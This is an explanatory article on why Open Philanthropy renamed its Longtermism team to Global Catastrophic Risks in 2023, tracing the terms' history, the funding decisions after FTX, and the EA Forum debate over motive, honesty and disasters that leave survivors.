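# Open Philanthropy's 2023 change from "longtermism" to "global catastrophic risks"

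## What Open Philanthropy called its risk work before 2023

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of work on the risks of AI, renamed its Longtermism team the Global Catastrophic Risks team. It also renamed its Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) team Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. People well outside the two teams paid attention because groups that depend on grants tend to describe their work in their funder's words.

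Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell Labs, inside the charity evaluator GiveWell, and has since become Coefficient Giving, according to an editor's note to Karnofsky's *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (2014). It mainly directed the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Staff investigated and recommended grants, and the couple, through their foundation Good Ventures, made the final decision on how to divide the capital. *EA is more than longtermism*, a post on the EA Forum, estimated that Open Philanthropy provided around 60 percent of all the money that the effective altruism movement deployed in 2021.

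### The terms

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. The EA Forum is its main discussion site. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future, and so the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Many people in the movement hold this view.

A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of an event that could do severe harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. The term "existential risk" is narrower and covers only risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A commenter on Barnes's *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* gives the example of a virus that kills half of humanity. The deaths of some four billion people would be a global catastrophe, but the other four billion would still have their farms, libraries and universities. The event would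 be an existential catastrophe only if their descendants never rebuilt what the virus destroyed.

How much this distinction matters depends on whose lives one counts. For someone who counts only people alive now, a virus that kills everyone is about twice as bad as one that kills half the population. For a longtermist, it may be many orders of magnitude worse, because it also prevents all later generations from existing.

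### The original name

Open Philanthropy had used the name "global catastrophic risks" years before adopting it in 2023. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grantmaking on AI governance, pointed this out that October in Open Philanthropy's question session on the EA Forum, linking to posts from 2015 and 2018. The name is at least a year older than the 2015 post.

In June 2014, when the project still published on GiveWell's blog, Open Philanthropy (2014) laid out which global catastrophic risks it might fund work on. It defined them as risks bad enough to change humanity's "very long-term trajectory" for the worse. The outcomes ranged from a dramatic slowdown in the rise of living standards to the end of industrial civilisation or human extinction. This definition was based on the harm's effect on the far future, whereas "global catastrophic risk", on a plain reading, refers to the harm's size.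 The original label therefore had a good deal of longtermism built into it before anyone at the organisation used that word for a team.

The case for entering the field also relied on the far future, though not entirely. Natural catastrophes are so rare that the expected deaths from them in an average year were low, perhaps in the hundreds or thousands. The area's importance therefore depended on new technologies, which might be much more likely to do devastating harm, or on the moral weight one gives to future generations. Future generations also helped explain why so few others funded such work, because much of the benefit goes to people who cannot hold today's institutions to account. The staff rated the whole area lower on tractability because a philanthropist would struggle to know whether the money was reducing any risk.

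Biosecurity was first on the 2014 shortlist, followed by research on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate). AI was third, though staff disagreed about whether it belonged there. Holden Karnofsky, an Open Philanthropy co-founder, noted that he saw AI as more promising than his colleague Alexander Berger did, "to a fairly substantial degree". In early 2015, Open Philanthropy made a full-time biosecurity hire its highest priority and left AI in the second tier, alongside geoengineering and geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

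In August 2015, Nick Beckstead explained the thinking behind the category in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*. He wrote that a major reason for the work was that a severe enough catastrophe might put civilisation on a worse long-term course. He contrasted Open Philanthropy's approach with one he associated with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies AI risk. As he described their view, the far future outweighs all other moral considerations and humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, so preventing extinction is overwhelmingly more important than preventing lesser disasters. Open Philanthropy worked on the lesser disasters too. The word "catastrophic" therefore reflected a disagreement about whether a disaster with survivors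 could still damage the far future, which both sides took seriously.

The category's contents changed faster than its name. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* listed two main developments under the heading "Global catastrophic risks": a candidate had accepted the biosecurity job, and staff had spent significant time on a $1.2 million grant concerning advanced AI. By March 2016, Open Philanthropy's focus-area page, *Global catastrophic risks* (2016), listed only two programmes: Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness, and Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence.

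### How "long-termist" came in

Open Philanthropy began using the term "long-termist" when considering how to divide its money. It already used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs, part moral, part factual and part methodological, that favours a certain kind of giving. Its plan for 2017 gave three examples: a focus on present-day human welfare, on present-day animal welfare and on global catastrophic risks. In January 2018, Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, replaced the third with a "long-termist" worldview and called the other two "near-termist".

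Someone with a "long-termist" worldview, as it was then spelled, would judge a grant by how much it improved the odds of a good long-term outcome for civilisation. Karnofsky described this worldview as combining two commitments. The first came from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about how to value lives that may or may not come to exist, and held that creating a person with high well-being counts for at least 1 percent as much as raising an existing person from low well-being to high. The second was methodological, and required being comfortable with claims such as that good philanthropy may have a nontrivial effect on whether a very large and flourishing future civilisation comes about.

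"Near-termist" worldviews judged grants over a shorter period, and Karnofsky suggested two definitions. One counted only good that people could in principle observe within about 50 years. The other included benefits to future generations, but capped them at something like 10 to 100 times the number of people alive today. Near-termism had one version that counted only humans and another that included animals. Long-termism could have been split the same way, but Karnofsky thought both versions would recommend nearly the same grants, so he treated them as one worldview.

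Karnofsky wanted separate worldviews because comparing all grants on a single scale would have sent all the funding to one of them. He put the chance at "easily over 10%" that he would eventually come to think preventing extinction worth at least a trillion times what a simple count of lives saved today implies. Ten percent of a trillion is a hundred billion, so preventing extinction would win every comparison in an ordinary expected-value calculation, however speculative the original estimate.

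Karnofsky had four objections to an entirely long-termist portfolio. First, the long-termist and near-termist outlooks may have no common unit of value, so a comparison between them would depend on which unit was chosen. For example, if the unit is a human life, even a modest probability that chickens matter morally gives them a large claim on the budget, but if the unit is a chicken's life, a modest probability that only humans matter has the opposite effect. Second, he thought it circular to answer people who distrust speculative calculations with a speculative calculation. Third, nobody could observe the effects of most of the work in such a portfolio, which would make it hard to learn or to build a track record. Fourth, the portfolio would exclude even extraordinary chances to do good in the near term.

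His solution was to split the capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for grants. Open Philanthropy tentatively expected to recommend at least 50 percent for a cluster of long-termist buckets and about 10 percent for "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. The new term "long-termist" described a standard that could be applied to any grant, whereas "global catastrophic risks" had described a type of event. Open Philanthropy now described reducing these risks as some of the most promising work by the long-termist standard, with promoting international peace as another candidate.

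Karnofsky also wrote that a big enough reduction in catastrophic risk could be justified by its benefits "for the current generation alone". This is the present-people case, which argues for reducing a risk by counting only the benefits to people alive now. Open Philanthropy published it in the same post that divided its budget by attitudes to the long term.

The page for a 2018 conference talk, Zabel's *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*, still uses the older name, presenting "global catastrophic risk mitigation" as a major category of the organisation's work. Open Philanthropy's planning documents came to use the newer terms "near-termist" and "long-termist". *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* quotes the previous year's plan, in which the organisation weighed bigger budgets for "near-termist causes" against holding money back for "long-termist work".

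### Renaming the other half in 2021

The people on the near-termist side disliked their label. Berger, who led that work, described its history in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. (80,000 Hours gives career advice within effective altruism, and its host mentioned that Open Philanthropy had been its largest funder for a few years.) The first name was "short-termism", which Berger called "even more of a slur", and "neartermism" was only a marginal improvement. Both names defined the work only by contrast with longtermism. Staff brainstormed alternatives and surveyed people inside and outside the organisation, and "Global Health and Wellbeing" came out best. "Evident impact" finished about third. Berger thought that phrase was partly right because his side valued feedback and evidence, but he saw those as means to an end. He also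 complained that "neartermism" sounded like a position in population ethics, or a belief that helping people sooner is better in itself, and he did not hold the latter view.

Karnofsky had made the change official earlier that year in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, which announced that Berger would run the organisation jointly with him. He said that "Global Health and Wellbeing" referred to the outcomes the work was trying to maximise, and that "near-termism" gave the false impression that the work placed no value on future generations. The 2018 post supports the second point, because one of its two versions of near-termism counted future people up to a cap.

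Karnofsky then summarised how the halves differed:

- The Global Health and Wellbeing team gave more weight to evidence, precedent and track record, while the longtermist team often worked on problems where these were thin. He added that the former also backed a good deal of low-probability, high-upside work, such as policy advocacy.
- Global Health and Wellbeing grants were likelier to show a recognisable effect within about ten years, and so to allow corrections along the way. Some key premises of longtermist work might not become clear for decades or more.
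- Longtermist staff tended to ask how much a grant raised the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future. Their colleagues asked how much it increased health, in units such as years of life, or wellbeing.

Most of these differences concern evidence and feedback, and a person could take either side on them without a settled opinion on the moral standing of people not yet born.

The division of duties followed the same line. Berger took global health and development, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform, among other causes. Karnofsky kept biosecurity, AI, and the effort to increase the number of people "seeking to safeguard the long-run future", whether or not they belonged to the effective altruism community. That effort is a form of field-building, or work that brings people into a field and supports them there.

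Open Philanthropy now named one half of its work after the results it sought and the other half after a philosophy. Karnofsky did not apply his first reason to "longtermism", though it would have counted equally against that name, since the word does not indicate work on pandemics or AI.

### "Longtermist" money after FTX

In the same 2021 interview, Berger said the longtermist team was spending significantly less than its budget because it did not know where to put the money. By the end of 2022 the problem had reversed. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, along with the FTX Future Fund, another large funder of longtermist work. Projects that had counted on the Future Fund now sought money from Open Philanthropy, whose assets had shrunk as Meta's share price fell. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023* describes a 50 percent decline in assets and a later recovery.

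Karnofsky responded that November by pausing most new longtermist commitments. He expected the pause to last about a month, and made exceptions for urgent grants that seemed highly likely to meet whatever standard the organisation settled on. Besides FTX, he cited the growth of the longtermist community and the rise in Open Philanthropy's rate of spending, both of which he expected to continue. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, published on 30 January 2023, Karnofsky (2023) reported that the pause had ended about a month earlier and that grantmaking had resumed with a higher bar. Staff had ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months, and some from funders associated with FTX, and had estimated what level of spending they could sustain over 20 to 50 years.

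The pause covered longtermist commitments, which Karnofsky had defined as those within three programmes: Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness, and Effective Altruism Community Growth. The first two were the pair that Open Philanthropy had listed under "Global catastrophic risks" in March 2016.

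## The 2023 renaming and the reasons given for it

The argument behind the new names had circulated in effective altruism for more than a year. In *Post 45*, a February entry on his blog, Nanda (2022) complained that introductions to the movement spent too long on moral philosophy. He thought they could rely instead on the claims that AI has at least a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and that biological risks have at least a 0.1 percent chance. Accepting either claim, he thought, was reason enough to consider working on these risks. He used himself as an example, since he worked full-time on AI safety but did not really identify as a longtermist and gave people in the distant future significantly less weight than people alive today.

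His reasoning was partly tactical. Both claims sound strange to newcomers, and each further premise gives them another chance to disagree. Even without counting future generations, a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, since about eight billion people are alive. But a career decision depends on how much one more person can reduce a risk as well as on the size of the risk.

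Nanda also warned that newcomers who took this shortcut might learn that AI and pandemics matter without learning to search for the best ways of doing good. He wrote that a similar shortcut in the movement's early years could have produced a campaign against global poverty that never took up longtermism. He accepted that risk, but only for introductory material.

*"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"* (Alexander, April 2022) made a similar complaint about the movement's branding. Alexander cited a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If it arrived by those dates and went wrong, it could kill people who were under about 50 in 2022, along with everyone they know. Alexander therefore saw little sense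 in opening with the moral standing of people in the year 30,000.

He also looked for cases where a longtermist and a thoughtful "short-termist" would disagree. Suppose a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or have a 1 percent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only people alive now. A longtermist would much prefer to try to prevent the war. But Alexander had to assume that the poverty option was certain to work to make the totals match, and he doubted that real donors face such choices. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* made the same argument to readers outside the movement.

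William MacAskill, the philosopher whose book *What We Owe the Future* argued for longtermism that year, replied at length under Alexander's post. He cited tests by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which the educated public reacted about equally well to longtermism and to existential risk. Among terms for the risks themselves, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did best, well ahead of "existential risk".

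MacAskill's larger worry was that people would promote a means and lose sight of the goal. Someone who eats less meat for their health may swap beef for chicken. Similarly, people who care about AI only for their own generation's sake will want it sooner if they judge the danger to be small compared with what their generation could gain.

### The case from cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, took the present-people case to governments. Carl Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and EA Forum readers knew the argument by June 2023, before the working paper of 2024. The two define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Their calculation for the United States, with the figures from a 2025 revision, runs as follows:

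1. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, they combine to about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
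2. A package of measures, such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, arms control and AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over the decade.
3. The package would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
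5. Americans already alive would receive about 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

The third step has the least support. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their best guess is five in a thousand. But on their cautious assumptions, the benefit to living Americans would not cover $400 billion if the package reduced the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points.

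It is also easier for a measure to meet a government's standard of cost-effectiveness than a charity's. On the same cautious figures, the package would save about five million lives worldwide, at roughly $80,000 each. Alexander had estimated that charities of the kind GiveWell recommends could save 7,000 lives for $30 million, or about $4,300 each. A donor who counts only people alive today could therefore accept all these figures and still give to global health, unless the best measures in the package cost much less per life saved than the average.

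Shulman and Thornley argued that voters would reject the sacrifices a strict longtermist policy would require, and that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. They did not ask longtermists to give up their view.

### Zabel's memo

Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's field-building team, applied this thinking to recruitment in a memo titled *EA and Longtermism: not a crux for saving the world* (Zabel, 2023). A crux is a belief on which a decision depends, and Zabel no longer thought that a decision to work on existential risk depended on effective altruism or longtermism. She wrote the memo in July 2022 for people attending a retreat and published it on 2 June 2023. She called it her own hypothesis and "not an official Open Phil position".

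Many of the people Zabel was addressing had come to the work through effective altruism and then through arguments about the far future, and they recruited others by the same route. Zabel asked whether they would choose that route again if they woke up without their memories and heard that existential risks might be imminent. She doubted that they would settle on a demanding moral philosophy as the main way to interest other people. She thought they would more likely try to show that the risks were large and near, and that "you and your loved ones might literally die".

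She thought the case for this approach would have been much weaker ten years earlier, because the risks seemed more remote and caring about them took more philosophy. Since then, AI had advanced quickly and visibly, and more credible people had made the case for worrying about it. COVID-19 had made man-made pandemics easier to believe in, and respected institutions had handled it worse than many expected. She added, more tentatively, that events such as Brexit and Russia's war on Ukraine had accustomed people to sudden large changes. In a note added for publication, she ranked AI progress above all the other changes.

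The older route also had drawbacks. Some capable people found it too utilitarian or too philosophical, and "longtermism" suggested distant concerns, although the worry was about technology arriving soon. Zabel felt uneasy about introducing people to effective altruism in general while hoping they would end up in one part of it. Colleagues who worked on global health and animal welfare complained that the association with existential risk harmed their reputations.

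The strongest counterargument Zabel could think of was that she knew of relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risks who had come to the work through the idea of existential risk alone, though this seemed less true in 2023 than when she wrote the memo. This pattern is hard to interpret because the movement had put most of its recruiting effort into effective altruism and would have found most of its people there anyway. Zabel allowed for that and still found the share who came through effective altruism surprisingly large.

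She ended with a list of "anti-claims", positions she rejected but that readers might attribute to her. She wanted recruitment through effective altruism to stay strong, and proposed only "a medium-sized reallocation away from it" for a few years. She found both terms useful for what they name. She also thought that reducing existential risk could one day conflict with the goals of effective altruism, for example if the welfare of digital minds came to matter more than preventing AI from escaping human control. People who cared only about existential risk might then be less helpful.

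Zabel recommended putting "existential risk" first, rather than "global catastrophic risk", the broader term her team adopted. Jaime Sevilla, commenting the next day, preferred the broader term because he thought "existential risk" still depended on contested assumptions about humanity's long-term future. He cited Shulman and Thornley.

### When the names changed

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
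| Whole portfolio | Longtermism | Global Catastrophic Risks |
| Field-building team | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building |
| That team's aim | More people trying to make the long-term future as good as possible | More people trying to prevent catastrophic events |

Rose's *Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects* (2022) states the earlier aim, and Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* states the later one. Some of the old concern remained in the new wording, since the team still hoped to grow a community devoted to "protecting the future of human civilization".

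Open Philanthropy appears to have made the change without announcing it. Its *Research & Updates* lists no post about new names between May and November 2023. When it announced on 27 July that Berger would be its sole chief executive, it did not mention the new names. Its autumn newsletter referred to the "Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio" as if readers already knew the name.

Open Philanthropy probably made the change between 2 June, when Zabel still described herself as leading the "Longtermist EA Community Growth team", and 26 September, when it advertised "New Roles on Our Global Catastrophic Risks Team". The change could have come earlier if Zabel kept using an old name after colleagues had dropped it.

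Grant records cannot date the renaming more precisely, because Open Philanthropy applied the new labels to old grants. It filed *Aaron Mayer — Effective Altruism Community Growth Projects*, an $85,000 grant from July 2022, under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Two copies of another grant's description show that it also edited the text. In the version Good Ventures kept, $687,589 for the Global Challenges Project helps to grow "the community of people working to improve the long-run future". Longterm Wiki's *Global Challenges Project — General Support* reproduces a copy, with a date of March 2023, in which the grant supports people "focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". The amount, recipient and planned activities are the same in both.

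The new name first appeared prominently in the September hiring round. Open Philanthropy (2023) invited applications for more than 20 positions on five teams: AI governance and policy, technical AI safety, biosecurity, cause prioritisation, and capacity building, whose former name appeared only in a footnote. Staff lacked time to investigate grants, so they had turned down potentially promising ones and thought they were probably misallocating tens of millions of dollars. Only the cause prioritisation team was new. Muehlhauser said in October that it had existed for a couple of months.

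### The reasons staff gave

In October 2023, Open Philanthropy staff took questions on the EA Forum about the hiring round (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues 2023, *AMA*). Tom Barnes asked why "Longtermism" had become "GCRs" and how this would affect strategy. Cotra, who by then led the grantmaking on technical AI safety, replied that nobody needed "a long-termist philosophical stance" to work on AI risks and biorisks, and that the new name reflected this. She said Open Philanthropy had chosen it from a few contenders after "a survey process", but did not say whom it had surveyed or what the other contenders were. She saw no "sharp break" with how the teams had been operating, and no specific changes of strategy.

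Cotra's reason concerns who can do the work but leaves open how Open Philanthropy judges its value, since a funder can hire people with no interest in the far future and still choose grants for their effects on it. The job advertisements fit her account. For its general AI governance roles, Open Philanthropy wanted candidates "broadly sympathetic" to the premises in several essays, most of them about AI, and did not list longtermism as a requirement.

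Muehlhauser also pointed out that the name was the original one. Berger made a similar connection in early 2024, when Open Philanthropy put Howie Lempel in interim charge of the portfolio, recalling that Lempel had "led our first work on GCRs back in 2014". Both were right about the history, but the definition had changed. The 2014 definition depended on the far future, whereas the renamed team's page describes these as risks that "could endanger billions of people", a definition someone could accept without any view about the far future. The name's earlier use explains why it was available, but not why staff wanted to replace "longtermism" in 2023.

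### AI, FTX and the question of publicity

Public interest in AI grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February, Karnofsky (2023) announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety* that he would step away from running the organisation. Moskovitz welcomed the decision "as AI heats up". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy funded, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not appeal to future generations. A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team later wrote that colleagues had spent time finding more signatories. Zabel published her memo three days after the statement.

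Longtermism had acquired some unwelcome associations, including one with FTX. In April 2023, Crary (2023), a critic of longtermism, described longtermists as wanting to prevent AI and pandemic disasters so that humans or their digital descendants could survive for up to trillions of years and colonise planets around other stars. Someone worried about the next pandemic might well have hesitated to join a programme with that reputation.

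Staff connected only some of these events to their own decisions. In the hiring post, they cited "the global boom of interest in AI risk" as a reason to recruit, but not as a reason for the new name. Neither Cotra nor Muehlhauser mentioned FTX when explaining the name. People outside Open Philanthropy suggested that longtermism's public image drove the change, notably Barnes, who offered this as a guess in November.

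Zabel replied to him on 29 November, under *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (2023). "This isn't mostly a PR thing for me," she wrote, adding that she had shared a draft of her argument in the summer of 2022. She had noticed then that people doing outreach often cared mainly about catastrophic risks or AI, but described their interest in less accurate terms out of habit. She had since come to expect advanced AI sooner, which had moved her "substantially" towards "GCR" and away from "longtermism", because people were more interested in talking about the danger itself as it got nearer.

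Zabel wrote the draft four months before FTX collapsed, so the scandal cannot have prompted her argument. It could still have affected her later decision to publish or Open Philanthropy's later decision to act. She did consider reputation, since her June post weighed the "PR gap" between effective altruism and existential risk reduction, which she thought had narrowed or even closed. In November she was describing her own motives, not those of everyone who had a say in the new names.

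## The dispute on the EA Forum over what the new name leaves out

On 27 November 2023, Tom Barnes posted "Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift" on the EA Forum. Barnes, who called himself "pretty uncertain", thought the change might bring more money and people to the causes longtermists favour. But he feared it would also deprive longtermist work unrelated to catastrophes of resources, and leave the community with a poorer understanding of its own reasons. The post reached a score of 156 votes and drew replies from several people who worked on global catastrophic risks. Readers of Zabel's memo had raised some of Barnes's objections in June.

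### Signs of a wider move

Barnes saw Open Philanthropy's new team name as part of a trend that had lasted about six months. He also cited Zabel's memo, conversations with people in the field, and two funds open to small donors. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge 10 percent of their income to effective charities, launched its Risks and Resilience Fund the day he posted. Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, was renaming its Longtermism Fund the Emerging Challenges Fund.

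Giving What We Can had also renamed a cause area, from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks". Michael Townsend, a researcher there, told Barnes that the organisation wanted a term that suited both donors who hoped to safeguard future generations and those who hoped to protect people alive today, and that publicity was not the motive. He said it would still recommend projects that made sense only to a longtermist, and that some of Zabel's arguments had influenced the decision. Speaking for himself, he found longtermism very compelling and the move away from it disappointing.

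He gave a different explanation for the Longview fund. Giving What We Can had started it in 2022 and written its public communications, which created a conflict of interest once the organisation began evaluating other grantmakers. Townsend (2023) wrote in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* that Longview had therefore taken full ownership, and that the handover and new name meant no "material change to the fund's grantmaking". The conflict of interest does not explain why Longview dropped the word "longtermism".

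Much of the older thinking survived under the new names. Giving What We Can's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, a page once titled "Safeguarding the long-term future", still tells donors that these risks are largest in scale when one considers future generations, and warns that people who give future lives less weight may be less interested. According to Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund*, the new fund split its first round, of about £16,000 and $111,000, equally between Longview's fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund listed efforts "to build the longtermist community" among the possible uses of its share, so a donor could help spread longtermism through a fund whose name didn't suggest it.

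Arepo, a Forum user, doubted that there was much of a shift, since the organisations under Effective Ventures, the legal parent of several effective altruism projects, still seemed to favour longtermist work. In 2026 Longview Philanthropy announced that it was closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, after more than 2,000 donors and $3.5 million in grants, to concentrate on advising major donors.

### Motive and honesty

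Barnes guessed that concern about longtermism's image had driven these changes "almost entirely". He thought it wrong to persuade people with one reason while privately acting on another, so he found a change of wording without a change of motive "somewhat deceptive". The speed of the change also bothered him, because the movement had promoted *What We Owe the Future* heavily the year before and now seemed to be disowning the book's central term with little explanation. Nathan Young had complained in a comment on Zabel's memo that the movement had popularised a concept, let people misunderstand it, and then decided that it was not a high priority. He wanted somebody to acknowledge the mistake.

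Vanessa Kosoy, who worked on technical AI safety but was not a longtermist, objected to the phrase "PR concerns". She wrote that it implied that everyone doing the work was a longtermist and that talk of catastrophes was for the benefit of outsiders. In June, she had written in a reply to Zabel that she valued herself and the people around her far above strangers, and that the main case for preventing AI risk was that "otherwise we are all going to die". She wanted a broader coalition, which already included people like her. Zabel also denied that publicity was her main motive. David Moss of Rethink Priorities knew of no research on whether the new wording was better publicity.

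Kosoy's reply shows that the label can honestly describe a mixed group, but a longtermist grantmaker who uses it could still be hiding a motive. In June, a commenter called JBentham had suggested that people say what they believe and make it clear that they are also addressing those who believe something else. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, did this when it announced its own Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. It told donors that it was committed to longtermism and that a simple cost-benefit analysis could also justify some of the work.

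Arepo thought the earlier pitch had been "substantially more dishonest". Nanda, Alexander and Zabel had all appealed to the risk that the reader and everyone they know could die. But a disaster that kills 90 percent of humanity would probably kill the reader too, and people who care strictly about existential risk may set such disasters aside. In June, Arepo had imagined a recruit who joins to save their family, then learns that the work covers AI and sometimes pandemics that would kill everyone, but not nuclear war. Kosoy's position fits this criticism, since she considered the death of 99.99 percent of people about as bad as extinction.

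"Global catastrophic risk" is therefore the more accurate term for an appeal to self-preservation, provided that the organisations using it also work on disasters that some people would survive. Longview's fund did, by supporting work on nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy's hiring round that September included teams for AI and biosecurity but none for nuclear war.

### Disasters with survivors

Barnes objected that the term "global catastrophic risk" puts a disaster that kills 99 percent of people in the same category as extinction, even if humanity would recover from the disaster. He took the comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*.

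An invented example shows how much the comparison between extinction and a lesser disaster depends on whether the survivors rebuild. Suppose 8 billion people are alive and a trillion (10^12) more will live if civilisation continues. A disaster that kills 99 percent of the living kills 7.92 billion people. Extinction kills all 8 billion, so for someone who counts only present people it is 1.01 times as bad. For someone who counts future people equally, extinction also prevents a trillion lives. If the 80 million survivors of the lesser disaster are certain to rebuild, extinction is about 127 times as bad. If they have only a 90 percent chance of rebuilding, the lesser disaster also prevents an expected 100 billion future lives, and extinction is only about 9 times as bad.

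Now suppose the lesser disaster is 20 times likelier than extinction:

| Whose lives count | How much worse extinction is, if it happens | Which risk matters more, given the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Present people only | 1.01 times | The lesser disaster, by about 20 times |
| Present and future people, recovery certain | 127 times | Extinction, by about 6 times |
| Present and future people, 90 percent chance of recovery | 9 times | The lesser disaster, by about 2 times |

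With these numbers, a longtermist should put the lesser disaster first once the chance of never recovering from it exceeds about 4 percent. Assuming a larger future does not change this threshold much. If the chance is 10 percent, extinction is at most 10 times as bad as the lesser disaster, however many people might live later.

The Forum users titotal and Pablo argued about the odds of extinction and lesser disasters, and about the chance of recovery. Titotal thought lesser disasters were many orders of magnitude more likely than extinction, because a virus deadly enough to kill everyone would probably burn out before it reached every bunker, remote village and Antarctic base. Pablo replied that lesser disasters should be compared with all existential catastrophes, not just extinction. He added that people or machines might deliberately try to cause extinction, in which case the argument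 about burning out would fail.

Forum user titotal asked why survivors who could still read would not simply rebuild, and added that they would face less climate change, be less able to maintain nuclear weapons and be less likely to develop advanced AI. Pablo answered that a population of a few thousand would remain vulnerable for a long time, and that the total risk it would face before recovering was what mattered.

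In the example's terms, titotal wanted a figure far above 20 and a chance of recovery close to 100 percent, while Pablo wanted a lower chance of recovery. Either change strengthens the case for working on disasters that leave survivors. Pablo's would also make many of those disasters existential risks, so the choice of name would matter less. Arepo agreed with Pablo about recovery and thought the movement was far too confident that a collapsed civilisation would go on to settle space. Barnes's objection is strongest for someone who thinks that recovery is almost certain and that lesser disasters are not vastly more common than extinction.

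### The quality of the future

Humanity could also avoid every catastrophe and still end up with a poor future. Barnes imagined that preventing extinction secures 1 percent of what humanity could achieve. Going from 1 percent to 100 percent would then be worth 99 times as much as preventing extinction. He did not estimate how much of that gain a donor could bring about, but its size explains why some longtermists care about reforming institutions, or about investing money for later generations of philanthropists to spend. Such work does not obviously fit under a name that refers only to catastrophes.

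He also raised the possibility that preventing catastrophes could make things worse overall if the future will contain more suffering than happiness, for example because factory farming continues indefinitely. Some longtermists therefore prioritize "s-risks", or risks of suffering on a vast scale.

In a January 2026 reply, Vasco Grilo pointed out that both points apply equally to preventing human extinction. So they are objections to Zabel's proposed emphasis on existential risk as well as to Open Philanthropy's broader term, although "existential risk" at least covers a permanently poor future. Arepo agreed that longtermists had neglected the quality of the future, but blamed their preoccupation with extinction and hoped that more attention to other catastrophes would help.

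Stephen Clare suggested talking about "caring for future generations" instead. This would preserve the difference between temporary and permanent losses, and he liked its links with environmentalism and indigenous worldviews. However, it would poorly describe Kosoy's reasons.

Giving What We Can later broadened its own category, listing "stable totalitarianism" beside unsafe AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war in its 2026 appeal for the Risks and Resilience Fund. A longtermist would consider a tyranny a disaster even if it didn't kill billions of people, mainly because it might never end.

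### Whether the risks beat other causes for people alive today

Barnes doubted that someone who cared only about present lives should give to work on catastrophic risks. He guessed that reducing the suffering of farmed animals would do more good than trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, because the risk of one was so hard to influence, though he had not done the calculations. Effective altruists usually explain their gifts to global health and animal charities partly by differences in worldview. Barnes wondered why they would give to those charities at all if work on catastrophic risks did more good even without counting future people.

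He pressed Kosoy on this, asking about donations rather than careers because the best career depends on a person's talents. He asked whether an impartial donor who gave longtermism almost no credence would do more good by funding work on AI and other catastrophic risks than by funding global health or animal welfare. Kosoy said yes, and added that the argument did not require impartiality, since a disaster that killed nearly everyone would kill most of any group a donor favoured.

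Ian David Moss reported that rough calculations at his organisation, the Effective Institutions Project, also found preventing catastrophes hard to beat, even when he counted only effects within ten years, provided that one accepted expected-value estimates with very wide margins of error. The calculations did not include animal welfare, which Barnes considered the strongest rival. Moss thought that a respected evaluator had found global health to be the best cause among those with highly developed evidence, and that people had taken this to mean it was the best cause overall.

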